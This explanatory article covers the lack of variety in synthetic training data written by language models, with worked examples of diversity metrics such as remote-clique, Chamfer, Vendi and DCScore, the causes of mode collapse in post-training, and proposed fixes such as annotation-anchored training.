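# Lack of diversity in training data written by language models, and the techniques used to counter it

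## How language models write training data and how its variety is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Building one usually takes thousands of examples labelled with the right class, and for a long time people had to collect and label them by hand. A large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time after training on an enormous quantity of it, can write the examples instead. For instance, the developer asks it for a favourable review and labels the result "positive". Text that a language model writes for this purpose is *synthetic data*. The language model that writes it is the *generator*, and the classifier that learns from it is the *trained model*.

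Developers use language models to write training data mostly because it is cheap. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, repeat an estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Human sentiment labels for 3,000 sentences cost 221 to 300 dollars and took about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3 wrote as many labelled sentences in 46 minutes for about 14 dollars. But a classifier trained on 6,000 generated sentences reached an accuracy of 76 per cent, and one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88 per cent. One possible reason for the gap is a lack of variety in the generated sentences. Nadăs and his co-authors warn that a generator may return a limited range of texts when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

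### From a request to a trained classifier

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) ran the whole procedure on eight classification tasks and described it in enough detail to follow in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*. One task is SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

The prompt named a type of text, a movie review, and the label it should express, positive sentiment. Generation from instructions alone is called *zero-shot*, and adding a few sample reviews to the prompt makes it *few-shot*. Each call to the generator, a GPT-3 model now several generations old, returned 20 reviews of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. A prompt could carry only one label, so the program cycled through the labels to keep the classes balanced. After the first cycle, it also added earlier output to the prompts,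 one random example per label, so the generator was partly imitating its own output. The loop stopped at 6,922 reviews because pilot runs had shown little gain in the classifier's accuracy beyond that size.

The researchers then trained the 109-million-parameter version of BERT, a small language model from Google, to tell the positive reviews from the negative ones, and tested it on reviews from SST-2's test set. A classifier tested only on synthetic reviews would score misleadingly well, because the test set would be as narrow as the training set. Because both the writing and the training involve chance, the researchers generated three datasets for every setting and trained five classifiers on each.

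What happens inside the generator is simple to state. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever it has written so far. The software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and starts again. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its steps:

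$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ is everything before position *t*. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 at each of the first five steps of a favourable review. The same five-token opening then appears in 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the favourable reviews, or about 270 of the 3,461 in a balanced set of 6,922. Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each token is drawn, raises or lowers that share.

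A model learns these probabilities in two stages of training. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token of text that people wrote, so its probabilities roughly follow what people write. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant through imitation of example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) credits post-training with making modern models respond to instructions in the way people like, and cites several studies in which it also made the output markedly less diverse. Nearly all the models that developers rent to generate training data have gone through post-training.

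*Mode collapse* and *model collapse* are easily confused. Mode collapse occurs when a single generator concentrates on a few typical outputs even though many would be valid. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) connects the term with an older family of generative models. Model collapse occurs across a series of models, each trained on text that its predecessor wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that the rare content of the original data disappears first and the output later converges to a very narrow range.

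Some of the variety lost in model collapse is lost through random sampling, even if no model is defective. A kind of review that turns up once in ten thousand draws will be missing from about half of all sets of 6,922 reviews, since (1 − 1/10,000)^6,922 is roughly 0.50, and a model trained on one of those sets gets no examples of it. Mode collapse adds to the loss by making more kinds of review this rare. How far the process goes in practice is disputed, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions.

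### Three aims that compete

A developer wants the synthetic reviews to have three properties. *Variety* means that the reviews differ from one another and cover the cases that real reviewers produce. *Label accuracy* means that each review fits the label the developer requested. *Realism* means that the set as a whole resembles real reviews in topic, style and label.

Variety, label accuracy and realism are each easy to achieve if the others don't matter. Chung and colleagues point out that randomly generated text would be enough for variety, and a limited stock of correct text would be enough for label accuracy. In the film example, 6,922 random strings of words would make a varied dataset with meaningless labels. One correctly labelled positive review and one correctly labelled negative review, copied 3,461 times each, would give a label accuracy of 100 per cent but leave the classifier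 only two distinct reviews to learn from. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a similar case, a model that never states a falsehood because its only output is "I am a language model". Real reviews labelled by coin toss would match the world in topic, style and even the balance of labels, but about half of the labels would be wrong.

Variety in training data can conflict with label accuracy. For example, a review that praises the cast but criticizes the script adds variety to a set of wholly positive reviews, but it is also more likely to be mislabeled.

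Making a dataset more varied can make it less realistic. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, define a highly diverse dataset as one that spreads evenly over all possible samples. Nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish, so they suggest an even spread over natural sentences instead. Real data isn't spread that evenly. Film reviewers, for example, presumably write about the plot far more often than about the sound editing. A dataset that covered both topics equally would be more varied than real reviews but less like them. Sometimes the developer wants this, for instance when a classifier must not miss a rare complaint. In other cases, the classifier learns the wrong frequency for each topic.

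### Counting word sequences and measuring distances

The oldest measures of variety look only at words. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the measure is a ratio:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The phrases "a great movie" and "a great film" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so the ratio of different sequences to total sequences is 0.75. This ratio tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so it is a fair comparison only between sets of similar size. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for meaning. "A great movie" and "one superb picture" share no words and score 1.0, the maximum, although they express the same opinion.

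Most recent measures therefore start from *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, in effect a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance *d* between two points is usually the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Given *n* texts and all the distances between them, the most popular summary is the mean over all pairs, which Chung and colleagues report under the name *remote-clique*:

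$$\text{remote-clique} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

*Directed Diversity* (2021), whose formula Chung and colleagues adopted, divides by *n*² and so counts each item's zero distance to itself. For thousands of items the difference is negligible. The same work also offers the *Chamfer* distance, which ignores everything except each item's nearest neighbour:

$$\text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

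Remote-clique and Chamfer can disagree about which of two datasets is more varied. Four items at 0, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.1 on a line form two tight pairs. Their six pairwise distances are 0.1, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1, so remote-clique, the average, is 0.70. Every item's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, so Chamfer is 0.10. If the four items are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1.1, with gaps of about 0.37, remote-clique falls to 0.61 and Chamfer rises to 0.37. The two pairs are therefore more varied than the even spread by remote-clique, but much less varied by Chamfer. In a dataset of reviews, the two pairs could be a stock rave and a stock pan, each with one reworded copy.

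Remote-clique gives high scores to points at the extremes, even when the middle is empty. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the worst case for sixteen points in a square, where stacking four points on each corner produces the highest possible mean distance, 0.91, while a visibly better spread scores only 0.71. Chamfer is unreliable when a set contains exact copies, which do occur in synthetic data. In an example from the same paper, a set of eight different points, each appearing twice, scores zero, which is lower than the score for a set with fifteen points on one spot and a single point elsewhere.

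### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different route, from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Ten species in equal numbers count as ten. Ten species of which one makes up nearly the whole population count as little more than one. To carry this over to texts, which don't come sorted into species, the Vendi score begins with a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and, typically, 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all pairs fill an *n* × *n* table *K*. The eigenvalues λ of *K*/*n* are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like population shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

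$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all items are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. Friedman and Dieng use a toy sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, which share neither shape nor colour. The formula gives 1.38 effective items; a sample with fifty of each would give exactly 2. Because the score is an effective number of items, it can show that one dataset is twice as diverse as another, which remote-clique can't.

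The user has to choose the score's similarity function, and that choice can determine the result. In the same four-point sets, for example, similarity could fall with distance $d$ as $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where *w* is a width that the user sets.

| Items at | Remote-clique | Chamfer | Vendi, *w* = 0.2 | Vendi, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| 0, 0.37, 0.73, 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 3.90 | 1.54 |

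With a narrow width, the Vendi score ranks the two sets as Chamfer does, finding about two and a half different items in the pairs and nearly four in the even spread. With a wide width, all the points count as rather similar, so the score depends mostly on their overall extent and the ranking reverses. A published Vendi score therefore means little without its embedding model and similarity function. Friedman and Dieng also warn that the score does not compare a dataset with anything outside it, so it should be used alongside a measure of quality; random strings would score very high.

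No common measure of diversity is reliable in every case. Mironov and Prokhorenkova ask for three properties: the value should rise whenever some distances between items grow and none shrink, a duplicate should always count for less than a new item, and small changes in distance should produce small changes in the value. No existing measure they examined has all three, and the two they built with all three are too slow to compute in practice. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure for points in Euclidean space to fill this gap. It also gives simple examples, using points on a line, in which both remote-clique and the Vendi score fall when a duplicate moves away to become a distinct item.

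Toy cases prove that a measure can fail, but not how often it does. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, controlling how many topics were present, how evenly the sentences were spread among them, and how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order, with a perfect ordering scoring 1. Averaged over the three kinds of change, graph entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to all the others are distributed, did best at 0.88. Chamfer reached 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Remote-clique did well on simulated points but dropped to roughly half that level on real sentences, and they advise against using it. They recommend Chamfer for measuring the number of topics covered, which is closest to what developers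 of synthetic data worry about.

Remote-clique's failure in that test was partly due to the embeddings, since it did reasonably well on the number of topics and on evenness with a different embedding model. The test also used encyclopaedia sentences, whose topics are far more distinct than the moods of film reviews, so its results may not apply to such reviews. Remote-clique is still the most common measure in the literature, but it is safest to read it as a measure of spread, which can rise while a dataset still consists of a few clusters.

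### What DCScore adds

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, designed a measure for this use in particular. Their *DCScore* treats variety as a guessing game. Each of the *n* texts counts as a class of its own, and the question is how surely a classifier that knows only the similarities could assign every text to itself. The calculation embeds the texts, fills the table *K* of similarities, and converts each row into probabilities:

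$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(K_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad \text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{ii}$$

If all *n* texts are identical, each has a 1/*n* chance of being assigned to its own class, and the sum is 1. If they are all clearly different, each chance is close to 1 and the sum approaches *n*. DCScore is therefore an effective number, like the Vendi score. Zhu and colleagues prove that it has other sensible properties. For example, merging a dataset with a copy of itself leaves the score unchanged, whereas Chamfer would drop to zero.

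These measures were designed to account for meaning, which n-gram counts don't, and to run quickly. The Vendi score uses eigenvalues, and the work of computing it generally grows with the cube of the number of texts, while the work for DCScore grows with the square. On 64,000 SST-2 texts with a Gaussian similarity function, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. With plain inner products as the similarity function, the Vendi score can be computed with a shortcut, and it took 76 seconds while DCScore took 112.

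It is less clear whether DCScore measures variety any better. Zhu and colleagues generated datasets at rising temperatures, on the reasonable assumption that higher temperature means more varied text, and checked whether the scores rose too. For classification data from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, without examples in the prompt, the rank correlation was 0.996 for DCScore, 0.996 for the Vendi score and 0.991 for the ratio of distinct n-grams. It was −0.11 for K-means inertia, which sorts the texts into clusters and adds up their squared distances from the cluster centres. The test can therefore identify a poor measure, but it hardly separates the other three. Agreement with three human judges was good, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. In the benchmark by Su and colleagues, however, the Vendi score did better than DCScore on real sentences.

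DCScore also depends on the constant τ. Two texts with similarity 1 to themselves and 0 to each other should score 2. They score 1.46 at τ = 1, where each has only a 0.73 probability of being classified as itself, and 2.00 at τ = 0.1. But when Zhu and colleagues tried very small values of τ, the score's agreement with sampling temperature weakened and in places turned negative. So the τ that makes DCScore easiest to interpret does not always rank datasets best.

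### Checking the labels, the resemblance and the trained model

Variety has more measures than the other aims of generated data, such as label accuracy. To check label accuracy, for example whether a review written as positive really is positive, Chung and colleagues generally used a classifier trained on real data. For SST-2 they used GPT-3 itself with a few examples, because it was more accurate than the classifier. Both kinds of model make mistakes, probably most often on unusual texts, so some of the apparent drop in label accuracy in a varied dataset may come from their errors.

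They measured realism as the average distance between generated and real texts, where smaller is better. This measure can rate copies of a single text as more realistic than a perfect replica of the real data. If the real data are the two pairs at 0, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.1, a perfect replica lies at an average distance of 0.525 from them, while four copies of a single item at 0.55, where no real item exists, lie at 0.50. Average distance favours typical texts, so a generator that repeatedly writes the most middling review can score well.

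The trained model gets its own mark from its answers on real test data. Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, will do for SST-2, where the classes are of similar size. It misleads when one class is rare. For each class, *precision* is the share of the classifier's assignments to that class that are right, *recall* is the share of the class's real members that the classifier finds, and F1 combines them. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of F1 over all *C* classes:

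$$F1_c = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}_c \cdot \text{recall}_c}{\text{precision}_c + \text{recall}_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

Suppose a test set has 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and a classifier labels every review positive. Its accuracy is 90 per cent. Its F1 is 0.95 on the positive class and zero on the negative class, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

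## Why the same request brings back similar items

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, using the default temperature and reasoning settings. Nearly all the answers came from a handful of cities, and the great majority were Valparaíso, Chile, whether or not the model could see the user's earlier chats. They also mention a dataset of GPT-4 stories in which 59 per cent begin with "Once upon a time". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model five times for a joke about cars and got the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tyre from running over a fork in the road.

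Each of these answers is acceptable by itself, since Valparaíso is a city and the joke is about cars. But a developer who needs 3,000 examples of humour for a classifier pays to generate the same few examples many times.

### Calls that share no memory

When a program sends the same request a thousand times, the generator starts afresh on every call. Nothing in the new call records which cities the earlier ones returned, so the likeliest city keeps coming back. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two separate answers to one prompt are the same. If answer *i* has probability $p_i$, then

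$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For *K* equally likely answers, *C* is 1/*K*, so 1/*C* can serve as an effective number of answers.

Some repetition would occur even with an ideal generator, because each call is independent of the earlier ones. If the generator gave each of 1,000 cities the same probability, 1,000 calls would return about 632 different cities, whereas a person crossing names off a list would get all 1,000. If one city instead had a probability of 0.9 and the other 999 shared the rest equally, 1,000 calls would return about 96 different cities. Independent calls therefore account for roughly 370 of the missing cities, and the uneven probabilities account for more than 500 others.

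Another reason the lack of memory can't fully explain the similarity is that film reviewers don't consult one another either, yet their reviews vary a great deal. They have seen different films in different moods, and some disliked what they saw. A developer who sends the prompt "write a positive film review" 3,000 times holds all of this fixed, so any variety has to come from the random draws of tokens. Asking for twenty reviews in one call, as Chung and colleagues did, lets the generator write each review with the earlier ones in view. That can reduce repetition within a call, but not between calls.

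### Typicality bias in preference data

The lopsided probabilities come largely from post-training. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that next-token probabilities typically fall steeply from the most likely tokens to a long tail of unlikely ones, but they leave open which part of training causes this. Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation involving the people who rate a model's output.

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*, to predict the raters' choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer *y* beats answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores:

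$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(y)-r(y'))\big)}$$

Further training pushes the generator towards high-scoring answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these scores favour ordinary text. Psychologists have long reported that people like what is familiar, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater who compares two equally good jokes will therefore lean, on average, towards the more conventional one. To express this in a formula, one needs a measure of how conventional a text is. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the base model gives it, which is high for the kind of text that people usually write. The score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is then

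$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, α is the weight raters give to typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Training doesn't simply maximise the score. It maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

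KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, the quantity $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$ has to be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the higher one would improve the total. Solving for π gives

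$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The next step is to put the biased score into this formula. The noise term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The typicality term, $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$, is just $\pi_{\text{base}}$ raised to the power α/β, and it merges with the $\pi_{\text{base}}$ already there. With γ written for 1 + α/β, and the prompt *x* dropped from the notation, the result is

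$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma} \cdot e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α is above zero, γ is above 1. Among answers of equal quality, the second factor is the same and cancels out, so their relative probabilities depend only on their base probabilities raised to the power γ. A request for a film review or a joke has many answers of roughly equal quality, so the model tends to give the more typical ones.

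Suppose four equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

| γ | Probabilities of the four answers | Chance that two draws match | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
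| 3 | 0.64, 0.27, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.001, almost 0 | 0.90 | 1.2 |

The effective number in the last column is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score. In a set of 3,461 positive reviews, the rarest of the four answers would appear about 346 times if the base model wrote them, and about 35 times at γ = 3. Sampling at a temperature of one third also cubes probabilities and rescales them. But here the operation applies to whole answers, and training builds it into the model's weights, so it persists when the developer sets the temperature to 1.

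Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a public dataset whose raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

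These tests are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Pairs matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or style, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and better, so part of the measured α could reflect real quality. GPT-4 was the judge in at least one of the four further datasets, so the pattern there isn't evidence about people. The derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, whereas the fit used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, and γ would reach 3 only if β were about 0.003. The HelpSteer test doesn't measure β, so it can't show how much typicality bias sharpens a model's output.

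### Small majorities

The same formula can narrow a model's output even if raters don't prefer typical answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that the exponential term turns a small gap in reward into a strong preference when the penalty weight β is small. Suppose 55 per cent of raters find one sarcastic comment funnier than another. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a gap in reward of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the two comments are equally likely under the base model and β is 1, the trained generator produces the favourite 55 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.05 about 98 per cent, although 45 per cent of raters preferred the other comment.

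Dierking and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to imitate answers from one side only. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, the models gave that side's answer to nearly all the questions held back for testing. They also favored that side on subjects absent from the training data and when answering in their own words.

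The copies also became harder to steer as training went on. Explicit instructions to answer from the other side worked less and less often, mostly because the model could no longer tell which answer matched that side. Further training only on matching answers to sides restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment used a one-sided signal by design, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as a picture of commercial models, whose training mixes many objectives. The result still matters for synthetic data, because a developer who wants an unusual opinion in a dataset needs a generator that can produce it on request.

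### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Typicality bias and small majorities both arise in preference training, which usually comes after the model has learned to imitate example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines which stage reduces diversity, using a family of open models called Olmo 3. Its developers published the training data and a version of the model from the end of each stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

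The versions follow three paths from the same base model. On the *Think* path, which produces a model that reasons before it answers, the imitation data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The *Instruct* path started from the Think model after its imitation stage and added training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both paths then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. The *RL-Zero* path applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, which Karouzos and colleagues measured as the mean embedding distance between answers (remote-clique).

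| Path | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the Think path, nearly all the loss of diversity came before any preference training, so typicality bias among raters can't explain it directly. The bias may have acted earlier, though, during the two teachers' own post-training. Instruct lost a further 23 points during preference training, as one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' argument. RL-Zero, which used neither imitation nor human preferences, kept nearly all its diversity but remained much less capable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50 to 61 per cent right, against 93 for Think and 80 for Instruct.

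Karouzos and colleagues link the steep loss on the Think path to its two teachers. The synthetic worked answers of two related models cover a small part of the possible answers, and a model that imitates them learns to stay within it. The Instruct model's results are consistent with this, since it regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety when retrained on broader data. But no run changed only the number of teachers. Think and Instruct also differ in whether the examples contain reasoning and in where training started, so the comparison suggests the cause but doesn't isolate it. Broader data also didn't leave the final model more varied, as the two paths ended at almost the same low level.

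The answers narrowed far more in meaning than in wording. The mean distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. Both measures use the same embeddings, so they are not independent checks. Measures of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked these stories only with an n-gram measure would conclude that post-training had made them more varied.

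Karouzos and colleagues supplied an empty reasoning block to stop a Think model from writing hidden reasoning before it answered. The answers across its 16 attempts were as alike as before, with a small exception for stories, so the narrowing is in the weights and not in the format of the output. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on harder geometry problems.

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of variety remained when they compared only correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained. On mathematics it was 57 to 64 per cent, on one set of programming problems 38 per cent, and on another less than 10 per cent. Stories have no correct answer, so they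 can't be separated this way. But the training that made stories more uniform also improved them according to a language model judge, which preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero, whose stories were as varied as the base model's, won only about half of its comparisons.

### Fixes applied during training

A successful fix aimed at one suspected cause is better evidence about that cause than a comparison of finished models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) developed such a fix for the imitation stage in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They first asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories, had another language model label each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and computed the entropy of the labels as a measure of variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories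 than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed, and the largest models generally wrote the least varied stories. This matters to developers, who may reasonably assume that a larger generator produces more varied data.

One proposed explanation is that a model trained to imitate example answers learns both how to answer well and which subjects, settings and moods the examples happen to contain. Larger models fit the examples more closely, so they copy this narrow range of content more faithfully. In experiments, models that fitted the post-training data better produced less varied output, and adding more post-training examples reduced variety further.

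*Annotation-anchored training* separates the two lessons. It works as follows:

1. During pretraining, short tags stand in front of each passage of text and describe its content, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The base model learns to predict tags as well as text, and its tags are as varied as its training data.
2. During imitation, each example answer also has tags, but the training ignores the model's errors on them. The model learns how to write an answer that fits given tags, and its habits in choosing tags stay much as they were.
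3. When someone uses the model, it first draws tags at random and then writes an answer to match.

In one example, the tags named Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and the story followed from them. After ordinary imitation training, a model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 6.88 for story variety, against 8.56 for its base model. With annotation-anchored training it scored 8.30, which closes about 85 per cent of the gap. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost identical, at 62.3 and 62.4 per cent. When Springer and colleagues left the tags out of pretraining, or had the model write without them, variety fell most of the way back to the level of ordinary imitation.

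Springer and colleagues then trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, drawn from a large synthetic collection and limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained by ordinary imitation wrote about fewer topics when the data covered fewer. The limits affected annotation-anchored models much less, and in a parallel test that restricted the persona in the stories, the restriction hardly affected them at all. This is stronger evidence than the Olmo comparison, because only the range of the data changed. However, the experiments used small models, of at most 2.5 billion parameters, and did not test the effect of preference training. Developers who rent a finished model can't use annotation anchoring, because it begins with pretraining.

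Skobelev and colleagues found that training on varied examples widens a model's output, as expected if models copy the variety of their examples. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on answers that thousands of people gave to three large surveys. They then divided each model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) by the human one, so a ratio of 1 means equal variety and 2 means the model gives half as many effective answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1.

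On a second dataset, of people's solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models were therefore *more* varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound for any similarity measure with values between 0 and 1:

$$\big|C_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{model}}\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

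If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that closely matches the distribution of human answers cannot be much more repetitive than people.

More fine-tuning data made output narrower in the work of Springer and colleagues, but in this experiment it brought output closer to human variety. The two results are consistent because instruction examples cover a limited range of content, while survey answers reflect the disagreements of a whole population. Mode collapse therefore comes from what models imitated and which answers their developers rewarded, and is not inherent to language models. The remedy in this experiment requires a good supply of human answers, and synthetic data is supposed to avoid the expense of collecting them.

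### Whether all models give the same answers

Combining several models may do little to escape the habits of any one of them, because different models often answer the same request in similar ways. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

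Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a small one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using both the original answers and new ones from 15 more recent models. Their main objection is that a similarity of 0.8 was made to look extreme by comparing it with the median of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Such answers, for example a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the atmosphere, have nothing in common to begin with. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70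 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm sorted them by their embeddings. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Among pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The share was two to three times as high among the original same-request pairs. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from the answers sharing a subject, a language and a format, but not all of it.

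The comparison also helps interpret remote-clique scores. With the embedding model used in these studies, answers to one prompt that all express different ideas would be expected to have an average distance of about 0.3. The new models' metaphors averaged about 0.2. A set with no repeated ideas can therefore score as low as 0.3, even though the maximum is near 1.

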